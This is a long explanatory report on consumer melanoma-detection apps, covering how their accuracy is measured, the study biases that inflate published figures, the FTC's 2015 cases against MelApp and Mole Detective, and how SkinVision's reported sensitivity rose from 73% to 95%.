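# Why consumer diagnostic apps underperformed their validation claims: the record of melanoma apps

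## What a melanoma app does and how its accuracy is measured

A melanoma app is a phone program that takes a photograph of a mole or other mark on the skin and rates how likely it is to be cancer. Companies have sold such apps since 2011, mainly to people with no medical training who are deciding whether to see a doctor about a mole. The published accuracy figures have often been high, but researchers who later tested the apps independently, or followed the people who used them, have usually found weaker results. Explaining the difference requires some knowledge of the disease, how the software processes the photograph, and the few fractions that nearly everyone uses to report results.

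### Melanoma and early detection

Melanoma is a cancer of the melanocytes, the cells that make the skin's pigment. Melanoma confined to the outermost layer of skin is called melanoma in situ. Once it breaks through into the layer beneath, it is invasive and can spread through the lymph and blood. Melanoma makes up about 4% of skin cancers but causes up to 75% of skin cancer deaths, according to estimates that Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues (2020) cite in *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*. Most other skin cancers are basal cell and squamous cell carcinomas, which are far less often fatal. Some apps check for all of these, and for premalignant growths such as actinic keratosis, a patch of sun-damaged skin that can become a carcinoma. A good score for "skin cancer" may therefore mostly reflect accuracy on the more common, less dangerous kinds.

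The argument for catching melanoma early is based on survival rates. SEER's *Statistics at a Glance*, a summary from the US National Cancer Institute, reports five-year relative survival of 100% for melanoma that has not spread, 76% once it has reached nearby lymph nodes and 34% once it has reached distant organs. It projects 112,000 new cases and 8,510 deaths in the United States in 2026.

These numbers do not prove that searching harder for melanoma saves lives. Between 1975 and 2010, five-year survival in the United States rose from 80% to 94%, but the death rate also rose, from 2.1 to 2.7 per 100,000, according to *Smartphone applications for triaging adults with skin lesions* (Chuchu, Takwoingi and colleagues, 2018). Over the same years, diagnoses of localised melanoma nearly quadrupled. If doctors find many more small, slow-growing tumours, the survival percentage goes up even when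 just as many people die. The death rate has fallen since about 2013, but better drugs for advanced disease also became available in that period. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises on screening, concluded in its *Final Recommendation Statement* (2023) that the evidence was insufficient to say whether skin examinations by clinicians do more good than harm in people without symptoms. HealthDay, a medical news service, reported that the three nonrandomised analyses behind that judgement showed no fall in melanoma deaths across the population over four to ten years.

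The panel's doubt applies to someone who photographs every mole each month because a subscription allows unlimited checks, but not to someone who has noticed a mole changing, which is a symptom.

### From photograph to rating

Some apps classify the image by algorithm. The early ones mostly relied on fractal analysis, which measures how irregular a shape or texture is, because melanomas tend to have ragged borders and uneven colour. Others compared the new photograph with stored images of cancers and harmless moles. Newer apps use a neural network, a program that learns from many labelled examples to tell the categories apart. SkinVision, the company behind one of the most studied apps, says it trained its algorithm on more than 200,000 images, chosen from 3.5 million photographs that dermatologists had reviewed.

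*An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* (Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues, 2023) describes the version of SkinVision that a Dutch health insurer offered its customers in 2019. The user photographs a spot on the skin, and the app checks that the picture is sharp and that the spot is centred and stands out from the surrounding skin. A neural network then rates the spot as low or high risk, and the user sees the rating at once. Dermatologists also review the photograph within 48 hours and can change the rating. Of 64,128 assessments, 4.8% produced no rating.

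Other apps contain no classifier. They forward the photograph to a dermatologist, who replies with advice, an arrangement known as store-and-forward. One product can offer both designs. SkinVision now sells an automated "Smart Check" and a "Standard Check" that specialists read in about 48 hours, and it recommends the second for spots that contrast poorly with the skin. Since dermatologists may also review a Smart Check, an accuracy figure for "the app" could describe the algorithm alone or the algorithm plus dermatologist review, and a study has to specify which.

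In a third arrangement, the algorithm is used in a clinic or pharmacy. HospiMedica's *CE-Marked Smartphone AI Enables Autonomous Skin Cancer Assessment at Point of Care* (2026) describes DERM Zero, a system that takes two photographs and gives a decision within seconds, without a clinician's review. Unlike the home apps, DERM Zero is run by a health service, which also makes the referral.

In Britain, a person with a worrying mole normally sees a general practitioner, who may refer them to a specialist. People use an app before seeing either. If it wrongly rates a melanoma as low risk, the user may never see the doctor who would have caught the error. A doctor will probably correct the opposite error, a harmless mole rated as high risk, but only after some worry, an appointment and perhaps a needless excision. Chuchu and colleagues conclude that the most useful apps would miss few melanomas,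 even if that meant more false alarms, but they note that such apps could fill clinics with healthy, anxious people.

### The accuracy measures

Researchers measure accuracy by comparing the app's ratings with what the lesions really are, as determined by a reference standard. Ideally, this standard is histology, which means examining removed tissue under a microscope. Otherwise, it is follow-up over time.

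Freeman and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with a hypothetical group of 1,000 adults, 3% of whom have a melanoma, and an app with 88% sensitivity and 79% specificity. The table below shows how many people would have each of the four possible outcomes.

| | Melanoma | No melanoma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| App rates it high risk | 26 (true positives) | 204 (false positives) | 230 |
| App rates it low risk | 4 (false negatives) | 766 (true negatives) | 770 |
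| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The measures are fractions of these cells:

- Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the app flags as high risk: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives).
- Specificity is the share of harmless lesions that it rates as low risk: true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives).
- Prevalence is the share of tested lesions or people that have the disease: (true positives + false negatives) ÷ everyone tested.
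- Positive predictive value is the share of high-risk results that turn out to be cancer: true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives).

The app misses about four of the 30 melanomas and raises about 204 false alarms. A user's chance of having melanoma is 3% before the test, roughly 11% after a high-risk result and about 0.5% after a low-risk result.

The 11% figure may not be bad. Smak Gregoor and colleagues note that dermatologists remove about eight harmless moles for every melanoma, which is almost the same ratio. The comparison is inexact, because a doctor has already examined those moles and a false alarm from an app is usually less serious than surgery. Overall accuracy, the share of all ratings that are right, would be a worse guide than any of the four measures, because an app that rated every mole low risk would be right for 97% of this group and would never find a melanoma.

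The 88% is uncertain because it comes from a test with only 26 melanomas. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from 70% to 98%. The app would miss nine of the 30 melanomas at the bottom of that range and fewer than one at the top.

Raising sensitivity tends to lower specificity, and vice versa. An app that called everything high risk would have perfect sensitivity and a specificity of zero, so either number alone is a poor measure of accuracy. Some apps add a "moderate" rating, and researchers have to decide whether to count it as a warning. Counting it raises sensitivity and lowers specificity without any change to the software.

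Specificity is measured per lesion, but a user may check several. With a specificity of 79%, someone who checks five harmless moles has about a 69% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent, though on one person's skin they are probably not fully independent. In the Dutch insurer's data, the algorithm rated 23.5% of assessments as high risk, but 37% of users got at least one high-risk rating from the algorithm or a dermatologist.

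### How prevalence changes the meaning of a result

Suppose now that only 0.3% of the people tested have a melanoma, and that the app is exactly as good as before. It takes 10,000 adults to supply the same 30 melanomas. The app again flags 26 and misses four, but the false alarms rise from 204 to about 2,094. The positive predictive value drops to about 1%, or some 80 false alarms for each melanoma found. The general formula is:

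positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

When the disease is rare, false positives far outnumber true positives. At a prevalence of 0.3%, raising the software's specificity from 79% to 90% lifts the positive predictive value only to about 2.6%. Getting back to 11% would take a specificity of about 98%.

A melanoma prevalence of 3% is too high for adults in general. SEER estimates that 2.2% of Americans will be diagnosed with melanoma at some point in their lives, and it counts 22.3 new cases per 100,000 people a year. Even a prevalence of 0.3% is more than ten times that yearly rate. But app users are not a random sample. Many check a mole because it worries them, and melanoma must be more common among such moles than national statistics suggest, though those statistics can't show how much more common.

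Matin and Dinnes (2021), in *AI-based smartphone apps for risk assessment of skin cancer need more evaluation*, ran a similar calculation for non-melanoma skin cancers. Using the British rate of 257 new cases per 100,000 people a year and an app with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, they calculated a predictive value of 1.2%, with around 20,000 false positives for every 100,000 users. A year's new diagnoses only roughly approximate the cancers present on the day of the test, but the predictive value would stay low even if the true prevalence were considerably higher. In the melanoma example, a prevalence of 1% would still give a predictive value of only about 4%.

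### How a study can overstate accuracy

An app's predictive value changes with the prevalence of melanoma, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Sensitivity and specificity depend partly on how researchers choose and check the lesions, though manufacturers quote them as fixed properties of the app.

The spectrum effect is the change in a test's measured accuracy when the mix of easy and hard cases changes. Tests err most on borderline cases, so measured accuracy is higher in a study with few of them. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the example of a pregnancy test, which would be more accurate among women at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some pregnancies are only days old.

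They also describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 97% in a study that compares clear hospital cases with unrelated patients, but 72% and 92% in a general population. If 10% of a family doctor's patients have the infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time based on the first pair of figures and 50% based on the second. Correcting for prevalence alone would not have revealed this gap, because the sensitivity and specificity themselves differ between the two groups.

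The direction of the effect is less settled for melanoma apps. Usher-Smith and colleagues expect sensitivity to fall and specificity to rise when a test moves to a setting where the disease is rarer. Matin and Dinnes argue that the narrow range of lesions in app studies has inflated both sensitivity and specificity. Harmless moles in a hospital study are often ones that worried a doctor, so they are harder to rate than ordinary moles, and an app might well do better on the ordinary ones. But some studies left out lesions that were difficult to diagnose, and people at home photograph scars and inflamed patches that may be missing from the training images, a risk that Sangers, Kittler and colleagues (2023) raise in *Position statement of the EADV Artificial Intelligence (AI) Task Force*, a document from European dermatologists. Measuring the net effect requires testing the app on the lesions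 people actually photograph. Specificity also depends on which harmless lesions are counted. SkinVision quotes a specificity of 80.1% "for clearly benign lesions", which excludes harmless moles that look suspicious.

Verification bias arises when a test's result affects who gets a definitive diagnosis. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* uses the PSA blood test for prostate cancer as its example. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, so they learn little about cancers in the men below it. Suppose that, in the group of 1,000 adults above, researchers removed and examined only the 230 high-risk moles and presumed the other 770 harmless. They would never discover the four melanomas the app missed, so they would report a sensitivity of 100%.

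A related problem, differential verification, occurs when some lesions get histology and others get a weaker check, such as a dermatologist's opinion. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (2023) notes that the resulting error can raise or lower accuracy estimates. For apps, Matin and Dinnes think this error has mostly overstated sensitivity, because without follow-up, a melanoma that both the app and the expert missed is counted as a correct result.

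An unevaluable image is a photograph for which the app returns no result. Refusing a blurred picture is sensible, and Sangers and colleagues want apps to do it. But researchers can overstate an app's sensitivity if they leave unevaluable images out of the calculation. If an app cannot rate six of 30 melanomas and flags 21 of the other 24, the study reports a sensitivity of 88%, even though the app flagged only 70% of all the melanomas.

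An app may fail more often on some spots than on others. Freeman and colleagues report that researchers struggled to take clear photographs of large lesions, ulcerated tumours, skin folds and tanned skin. Apps that need a spot to stand out from the skin may also have trouble with the 2% to 8% of melanomas that lack pigment. Researchers have sometimes made up to ten attempts to get a usable picture, more than most people would make at home.

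### The study that would answer the question

Freeman and colleagues describe an ideal study. Researchers would recruit the intended users, people at home with a mole or other spot that worries them, and let them choose the lesion and photograph it with their own phones. The analysis would include every lesion, even those the app did not rate. Someone who did not know the app's rating would diagnose each lesion reliably, using histology if it was removed and follow-up if not. The report would name the version of the app tested, because companies keep revising their algorithms. The Cochrane review of 2018 and the BMJ review of 2020 both found that the published studies fell well short of this standard.

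There are practical reasons for that, and not all of them reflect badly on the researchers. Surgeons cannot remove hundreds of harmless moles to check an app, so researchers would have to track people down and re-examine them months or years later. Melanoma is also rare. At a prevalence of 0.3%, 10,000 volunteers would yield about 30 melanomas, barely more than the number behind the 88% figure, which has a wide margin of error. Hospital studies are easier because the patients have plenty of melanomas and many of their moles will be examined under a microscope anyway. But doctors have already found those moles suspicious, so these studies have a good reference standard but do not test the app on its intended users. A clinician, rather than the user, usually takes the photograph too.

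### Three questions about an app

Even an ideal accuracy study would not fully settle whether an app works, because people mean at least three things by "works."

1. Does the algorithm classify images correctly? A researcher can test this with stored photographs and known diagnoses, with no users involved.
2. Do people who use the app get correct advice? This depends as well on which mole they choose, whether they can take a usable picture and how they understand the result. In the Dutch pilot study *Artificial intelligence in mobile health for skin cancer diagnostics at home*, only 22 of 50 patients managed to use the app without help.
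3. Does their health or care improve? This depends on what people do next, and on what they would have done without the app.

A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the next. Even an excellent algorithm gives poor advice if users photograph the wrong spot. Correct advice makes no difference to someone who had already decided to see a doctor, and it may do harm if a low-risk rating for one mole persuades a person to ignore another. Answering the third question requires comparing people who have the app with similar people who do not, preferably with access assigned at random. Dutch researchers ran such a trial with nearly 20,000 members of one health insurance plan. The Hospitalist reported from a 2026 congress that, over one year, people with free access were no more likely to be diagnosed with skin cancer than those without it, and they made more healthcare visits for benign lesions.

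## The first apps: small outside tests and two US deception cases

The earliest outside test that Freeman and colleagues found dates from 2012, a year after one of the first apps, MelApp, went on sale for $1.99. The largest early test followed in January 2013, when Wolf and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh published results for four apps in *JAMA Dermatology*. They tested each app on stored photographs of 188 moles and other pigmented spots. Doctors had already removed every lesion for histology, so the reference standard was good. Sixty were melanomas, 44 of them invasive and 16 in situ. The other 128 were harmless, mostly ordinary moles.

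Three of the apps used algorithms. The fourth sent the photograph to a dermatologist, who replied within 24 hours for $5, according to a news item from UPMC, the Pittsburgh hospital system. Wolf and colleagues did not name any of the apps, so readers could not tell which to avoid.

| App | What rates the photograph | Rating counted as a warning | Sensitivity | Specificity | Unevaluable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
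| 1 | Algorithm | "Problematic" | 70% | 39% | 6 (3%) |
| 2 | Algorithm | "Melanoma" | 69% | 37% | 3 (2%) |
| 3 | Algorithm | "High risk" | 7% | 94% | 17 (9%) |
| 4 | Dermatologist | "Atypical" | 98% | 30% | about 28 (15%) |

The sensitivity and specificity of an app that flagged moles at random would add up to 100% on average, whatever share it flagged. For example, an app that flagged 65% of moles at random would, on average, flag 65% of the melanomas and clear 35% of the harmless moles. The three algorithms' totals were 109%, 106% and 101%, and the dermatologist's was 128%. With this many lesions, only the dermatologist's total is clearly better than chance.

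The algorithm's 94% specificity is unimpressive because it rated so few lesions as high risk that it was bound to clear nearly all the harmless ones. It also missed 55 of the 59 melanomas it analysed. The 7% sensitivity doesn't count "medium" ratings as warnings, so the app may have been slightly more informative than its "high risk" label suggests.

Chuchu and colleagues report that the dermatologist missed one melanoma and could not classify another six. Counting those six as failures lowers the sensitivity from 98% to 88%. That is probably too harsh, since a customer who learns that a photograph can't be assessed still has a reason to see a doctor. The algorithms had fewer unevaluable images, but giving a confident answer for nearly every photograph doesn't make an algorithm safer if those answers are close to random.

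The specificity of 30% also looks poor because the harmless moles in the collection were unusually hard to judge. Doctors had cut out every lesion, so a decision made in person would have had a specificity close to zero on these moles. This comparison does not show that an online dermatologist is more accurate than a clinic visit.

Laura Ferris, who led the research, concluded that "we aren't ready to take the dermatologist out of the picture". The Hospitalist noted that the National Institutes of Health funded the study and that Ferris had been a consultant for MELA Sciences, which had its own melanoma-detection device. Her consulting work is a possible conflict of interest, though the photographs had fixed diagnoses and the apps produced their own ratings.

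### How the choice of photographs affected the scores

Wolf and colleagues left out lesions that were difficult to diagnose or had equivocal pathology. They also left out Spitz naevi, which are harmless moles that can resemble melanoma even under a microscope, and moles with moderate or severe atypia, meaning cells that look abnormal without being cancerous. This was reasonable because a researcher cannot mark an app's answer right or wrong without knowing the true diagnosis.

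As an invented example, suppose that 80 of 100 harmless moles look plainly harmless and 20 look odd, and that an app clears 60% of the plain ones but only 20% of the odd ones. Its specificity is 52% for all 100 moles, but rises to 60% if the researchers drop the odd ones, with no change to the app. Dropping the melanomas that make a pathologist hesitate can also raise sensitivity, because they are likely to include early ones with few of the usual signs.

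The photographs probably helped the apps too. Clinicians had taken them for medical records, and Wolf and colleagues discarded any of poor quality. Someone photographing the back of their own shoulder will often take a worse picture. The researchers also removed images with identifying features to protect privacy, which narrowed the set further.

Two of the algorithms failed to flag about three in ten of the melanomas, even though doctors had recognised these cancers, the pathology was unequivocal and the photographs were good. Because the choice of melanomas and images mostly favoured the apps, these low sensitivities are more convincing than equally low ones from a study that had chosen harder cases. Two features of the study may have worked against the apps, but neither does much to excuse the missed melanomas. The harmless moles were hard to classify, so the algorithms might clear more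 than 37% to 39% of ordinary ones. A company could also object that its app expected a fresh picture from a phone camera, not an archived one.

### MelApp and Mole Detective in two smaller tests

Robson and colleagues (2012) tested MelApp on patients in Britain, in a study that Freeman and colleagues summarise. General practitioners had referred 31 people with 35 pigmented lesions to an urgent cancer clinic, where a clinician took the photographs. MelApp returned no rating for 14 of the 35 lesions (40%). Only two of the 21 lesions it rated were melanomas. Ten of the other 19 had no histology or follow-up, only a clinician's opinion that they were harmless.

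With two melanomas, an app's measured sensitivity can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Freeman and colleagues put MelApp's sensitivity at 25% to 50% across the studies that tested it, so it must have flagged one of the two in this study. The more useful result is that MelApp failed to give an answer for two in five lesions, even with a clinician holding the phone.

Chadwick, Loescher and colleagues (2014), in *Mobile medical applications for melanoma risk assessment*, tested five named apps: SkinScan, MelApp, Mole Detective, Spot Mole Plus and Dr Mole Premium. They used 15 stored images of removed lesions, five melanomas and ten harmless moles, after excluding any lesion that an app could not analyse in ten attempts. Two apps identified none of the melanomas, and the other three each identified four of the five. Specificity ranged from 20% to 100%.

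The 100% specificity at the top of that range is no more impressive than the 94% in Wolf's study. SkinScan, a forerunner of SkinVision, scored 100% because it rated none of the 15 lesions as high risk. When its moderate rating was also counted as a warning, it caught one melanoma in five and its specificity fell to 60%. The app with 20% specificity flagged eight of the ten harmless moles. A person who checked the same mole with both apps could easily have received opposite advice, and Freeman and colleagues confirm that the apps gave conflicting recommendations for the same lesions in both this study and Wolf's.

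The table below shows how much these results can establish.

| Test | Melanomas flagged | Measured sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robson and colleagues, MelApp | 1 of 2 | 50% | 1% to 99% |
| Chadwick and colleagues, each of the three better apps | 4 of 5 | 80% | 28% to 99% |
| Chadwick and colleagues, each of the two worse apps | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% to 52% |
| Wolf and colleagues, the weakest algorithm | 4 of 59 | 7% | 2% to 16% |
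| Wolf and colleagues, the dermatologist | 53 of 54 | 98% | 90% to 100% |

Robson's interval is so wide that it excludes almost nothing. In Chadwick's study, one app detected four of the five melanomas and another detected none, but even that gap could be due to chance. If two equally good apps disagreed about four melanomas, all four disagreements would favour the same app one time in eight.

Small tests are better at refuting a strong claim than at supporting one. An app that truly caught 95% of melanomas would miss all five of Chadwick's about once in three million tries, assuming that its errors were independent and the lesions were typical. A score of zero is therefore damaging even with so few melanomas. A score of four out of five is much less informative, because an app that catches only 60% of melanomas would do at least that well about a third of the time. Measuring a sensitivity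 of about 90% to within five percentage points either way takes about 140 melanomas, more than twice as many as Wolf had.

Outsiders still run tests of this kind. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, Shah and Agarwal (2026) tested three consumer apps and the chatbot ChatGPT on 102 stored images, half of them malignant. Such tests are attractive because researchers can buy the apps and run the images without the companies' cooperation. But they measure only how well the apps classify images, not whether people at home get correct advice.

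### What the sellers advertised

In February 2015 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising, announced cases against the marketers of MelApp and Mole Detective. Both apps asked the user to photograph a mole and enter other information, then sorted the mole into one of three risk levels: low, medium or high. According to the FTC, the sellers deceived buyers by promising an accurate analysis of melanoma risk, even for early melanomas.

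Health Discovery Corporation, a Georgia company, launched MelApp in 2011. In launch material quoted by the trade news site Mobile World Live, the company promised help with early detection "with the goal of ultimately saving lives" and described the software as "highly sophisticated, state-of-the-art mathematical algorithms". VentureBeat reported that the app drew on an image database from Johns Hopkins. A good database may help a developer build an app, but it does not show how accurate the finished app is. In announcing its final order in April 2015, the FTC said the company had also claimed that MelApp's accuracy was scientifically proven.

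Kristi Kimball and her company, New Consumer Solutions, developed Mole Detective and began selling it in January 2012. A British company run by Avrom Lasarow took over the marketing that August and added versions such as Mole Detect Pro. The apps cost up to $4.99, and US sales for 2012 and 2013 exceeded $50,000, according to a law firm's summary of the complaint (Mondaq, 2015). That would mean at least 10,000 copies were sold.

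The advertisements survive in the FTC's *Exhibit A* (2015) and the other exhibits filed with the complaint. Mole Detective's listing in the Google store said that the app would "increase the chance of detecting skin cancer in early stages" and gave survival rates of 15% for stage four melanoma and 95% for melanoma caught early. The app scored moles by the ABCDE checklist that dermatologists teach patients: asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution (change over time). The website called the software "dermatologist-created", and a later site for Mole Detect claimed that it "saves lives".

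The same listing told users to see a dermatologist every year and a doctor about any mole with symptoms. It also said that only a biopsy could give a definitive diagnosis. These warnings mattered in the legal dispute because they affected whether a buyer would think the app could replace a doctor.

In one exhibit, a user complained in October 2012 that Mole Detective found signs of melanoma in every mole. A single review proves little, but it fits what Chadwick's team found. Freeman and colleagues give specificities of only 20% to 60% for Mole Detective and two of the other apps in the team's study.

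### What evidence existed and what the orders demand

The FTC argued that the sellers had made health claims without adequate evidence, so it did not have to prove that the apps failed. In August 2015 Jessica Rich, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, said that it had not found "any scientific evidence that Mole Detective can accurately assess melanoma risk", according to the FTC. There was also little published outside evidence. Freeman and colleagues found only Chadwick's 15 images for Mole Detective, and those images plus Robson's 21 rated lesions for MelApp. The two studies included seven melanomas in total.

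No court evaluated the science. Health Discovery settled without admitting to breaking the law, and Kimball neither admitted nor denied the allegations. A court entered a default judgment against Lasarow's company in May 2015, and Lasarow settled in August.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* on MelApp bars Health Discovery from claiming that a device detects or diagnoses melanoma or its risk factors, or that it improves a user's chances of finding melanoma early, unless the company already has human clinical testing to support the claim. Qualified researchers must conduct the testing, which must be blinded, match actual conditions of use, and include a representative range of skin lesions. The company must also keep the underlying data, including records of participants who dropped out, and let the FTC inspect them. The FTC's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order for Permanent Injunction and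 Other Equitable Relief* sets the same standard for Kimball and her company.

None of the three early tests would meet the orders' standard. Wolf and Chadwick used archived photographs, and Robson's clinicians took the pictures in a hospital clinic. The orders' requirements on use and on lesions address the problems that made these studies a poor guide to how an app performs at home. The orders set no minimum accuracy, so a company could advertise a mediocre app if a proper trial had measured its accuracy and the advertisement did not mislead.

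The payments were small. The MelApp order required Health Discovery to pay $17,693, although the FTC's press releases give the figure as $17,963. The order states that no part of this payment is a fine or penalty, though VentureBeat and others called it a fine. Kimball and her company paid $3,930. The settlement with Lasarow set a judgment of $58,623.42 but suspended it because he could not pay. The restrictions on future claims probably mattered more to the sellers than the money. The MelApp order runs until at least March 2035.

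### The dispute over the standard of proof

The commissioners approved each case by four votes to one. Ohlhausen (2015), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, agreed that the sellers had claimed without support that their apps judged moles more accurately than a person using the ABCDE checklist without an app. She would have backed a complaint limited to that claim.

She objected that the complaints accused the sellers of promising accurate analysis and a better chance of early detection without specifying a comparison. "Accurate compared to what?" she asked. An app might be better than a person checking their own skin and still be far worse than a dermatologist. She argued that a seller who advertises only the modest improvement should need evidence only for that. She feared that regulators could read the orders as demanding proof of dermatologist-level accuracy.

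Three of Ohlhausen's colleagues, Edith Ramirez, Julie Brill and Terrell McSweeny, answered in a joint statement, which she quotes. They thought it reasonable to read the advertisements as claiming that the automated rating was as accurate as a dermatologist, but they denied that the orders required such accuracy. If testing showed that an app was right 60% of the time, its seller could advertise that figure, as long as the advertisement did not suggest stronger scientific evidence than the seller had.

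Ohlhausen replied that this concession undermined the complaints. If the test is whether an advertisement conveys the right level of accuracy, she argued, the agency should establish what level buyers understood it to claim. The advertisements told people to keep seeing dermatologists, and the majority had no survey or other outside evidence of how consumers read them.

She seems right on that point, but the advice the apps gave weakens her reading. According to Freeman and colleagues, Mole Detective told users with a low-risk mole to monitor it and said no consultation was needed. For a moderate rating, which it described as "symptoms of melanoma", it told users to monitor the mole and schedule an annual dermatology appointment. An app that tells someone they need not consult a doctor about a mole is doing part of a doctor's job, whatever its store listing said. The advice also makes her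 description of the apps as relatively safe harder to accept, since the main danger is a melanoma that the app rates as low risk.

The majority's 60% example has its own weakness, because "accurate 60% of the time" describes overall accuracy, which can hide missed melanomas. Wolf's weakest algorithm was right about roughly 64% of the lesions it rated, so its seller could have truthfully advertised 60% accuracy even though the app missed 55 of 59 melanomas. An honest advertisement would need to give sensitivity and specificity separately and describe the lesions used to measure them.

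Ohlhausen's question about the comparison also applies to the early research. Wolf, Robson and Chadwick all compared the apps with a diagnosis, but none compared people who had an app with people who checked their moles unaided, so they could not show whether an app improved on the checklist it automated. The sellers had no such evidence either, which is why all the commissioners could agree that at least one important claim was unsupported.

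They disagreed about how much a seller should have to spend before making the next claim. A blinded clinical trial with enough melanomas to be informative would have cost far more than the roughly $50,000 Mole Detective earned in the United States. Ohlhausen warned that this burden would discourage useful health apps, especially for people with poor access to care. Her argument is plausible for an app that reminds people to check their skin, but less persuasive for one that tells them whether a mole is dangerous, because a missed melanoma is just as harmful when the app cost little to develop.

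Ohlhausen dissented again, for the same reasons, when Lasarow settled in August. Both apps left the market after the FTC's investigations, and the agency later brought a case over a blood pressure app. But the two melanoma orders applied only to the sellers they named. SkinVision, the successor to the app that rated none of Chadwick's five melanomas as high risk, remained on sale in Europe.

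## SkinVision's accuracy claim: how 73% became 95%

SkinVision went on sale in May 2011 and had made more than 1.8 million assessments by September 2018. Its published sensitivity rose from 73% in 2014 to 80% in 2017 and 95% in 2019, while specificity stayed at around 80%. *Development of Smartphone Apps for Skin Cancer Risk Assessment* (de Carvalho, 2019) reports that the company sponsored all three studies behind those figures. Andreea Udrea, a Bucharest researcher who advised SkinVision on its algorithm, co-authored each study.

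The figures look like one product improving on one test. But each study tested a different algorithm, on a different mix of lesions, and the researchers changed what counted as a cancer along the way. De Carvalho gives this history of the app:

| App version | Launch | Algorithm | Lesions covered | Main accuracy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2011 | Fractal rules, first version | Pigmented only | 600 images, compared with two dermatologists' opinions |
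| 2 | December 2012 | Fractal rules, second version | Pigmented only | 600 images, compared with two dermatologists' opinions |
| 3 | September 2014 | Fractal rules, second version | Pigmented only | Munich hospital study |
| 4 | July 2016 | Fractal rules, third version | Pigmented and non-pigmented | Eindhoven hospital study |
| 5 | January 2018 | Machine learning | Pigmented and non-pigmented | Earlier hospital cases plus users' photographs |

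The three fractal algorithms applied fixed rules to measurements of a lesion's irregularity. For its first three years selling the app, the company had no peer-reviewed comparison of the app's ratings with histology. It knew only how well those ratings matched the judgments of two dermatologists looking at pictures.

### Munich: 73% of which melanomas?

*Accuracy of a smartphone application using fractal image analysis of pigmented moles* (Maier, Kulichova and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of the second fractal algorithm on 195 pigmented moles at the University Hospital of Munich. The researchers photographed each mole before a surgeon removed it, so histology was the reference standard for every mole. Pathologists found 40 melanomas, 42 dysplastic moles (harmless, but abnormal in structure) and 113 ordinary moles. The app had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 83%, compared with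 88% and 97% for the dermatologists' diagnoses. Maier and colleagues concluded that the app was inferior to a dermatologist, even though SkinVision had helped pay for the study and two of the seven authors had been its consultants.

The app flagged 73% of 26 melanomas, although the abstract reads as if the figure covered all 40. Freeman and colleagues count 26 melanomas among 144 analysed lesions, and de Carvalho's summary of the study also gives 26. *Clinical and technical evidence*, a briefing from NICE, which advises England's health service on treatments and devices, gives a confidence interval of 52% to 88%. That fits 19 melanomas flagged out of 26. Flagging 29 of 40 would also round to 73%, but the interval would be narrower, at roughly 56% to 85%.

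The analysis excluded the other 51 lesions for three reasons. The app could not evaluate 20 of them. The researchers had taken at least three photographs of each lesion, and for 18 lesions the app's ratings were tied between low, medium and high risk. Another 13 lesions were each rated both high and low risk. NICE attributes all 51 exclusions to poor images, but by Freeman's breakdown most resulted from conflicting ratings of the same lesion.

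The true results for all 195 lesions must lie between those the app would have had if it were wrong about every excluded lesion and those it would have had if it were right about every one.

| | As published | Every excluded lesion wrong | Every excluded lesion right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 19 of 26 (73%) | 19 of 40 (48%) | 33 of 40 (83%) |
| Specificity | 98 of 118 (83%) | 98 of 155 (63%) | 135 of 155 (87%) |

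Neither extreme is likely. If a single photograph of each excluded melanoma had an even chance of a high-risk rating, the sensitivity would be 65%. That is a guess, but it is closer to what a person at home would experience than leaving those melanomas out, because someone who takes one photograph gets one rating and cannot know that a second photograph would have produced the opposite. The app gave inconsistent ratings for 31 of the 175 lesions it could evaluate, or more than one in six.

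The exclusions also removed a larger share of the melanomas (14 of 40, or 35%) than of the harmless moles (37 of 155, or 24%). With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance.

### Eindhoven: more kinds of cancer, and a questionnaire

People at home also worry about pink, scaly or skin-coloured spots, and basal cell and squamous cell carcinomas often lack pigment. In *mHealth App for Risk Assessment of Pigmented and Nonpigmented Skin Lesions* (2017), Thissen, Udrea and colleagues extended the app to nonpigmented lesions. A dermatologist at the Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven photographed 341 lesions in 256 patients. The researchers used 233 lesions to recalibrate the algorithm and tested it on the other 108, of which 35 were premalignant or malignant and 73 were harmless.

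The original algorithm did badly on the wider range of lesions. The table counts only "high risk" ratings as warnings. The numbers of lesions are calculated from the percentages that Freeman and colleagues report.

| Version tested | (Pre)malignant lesions flagged | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Harmless lesions cleared | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 of 35 | 26% (12% to 43%) | 55 of 73 | 75% |
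| Recalibrated, photograph only | 25 of 35 | 71% (54% to 85%) | 41 of 73 | 56% |
| Recalibrated, photograph and questionnaire | 28 of 35 | 80% (63% to 92%) | 57 of 73 | 78% |

The original version's sensitivity and specificity add up to 101%, about what random flagging would produce. SkinVision could fairly reply that it had built that algorithm for pigmented moles, so a test on basal cell carcinomas was outside its purpose. The app also gave moderate ratings, which came with advice to consult a doctor. Counting these as warnings raised sensitivity by 17 to 57 percentage points across the versions and lowered specificity by 11 to 45.

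After recalibration, the app detected 16 more cancers and precursors but raised 14 more false alarms. Adding patients' answers to a questionnaire about the lesion's texture, colour, shape, size and symptoms let it detect three more and halved the false alarms, from 32 to 16. The published 80% and 78% therefore come from combining a photograph with a patient's answers, whereas the photograph alone gave 71% and 56%. Patients at a dermatology clinic may answer such questions better than people at home, since some will already have discussed the lesion with a doctor.

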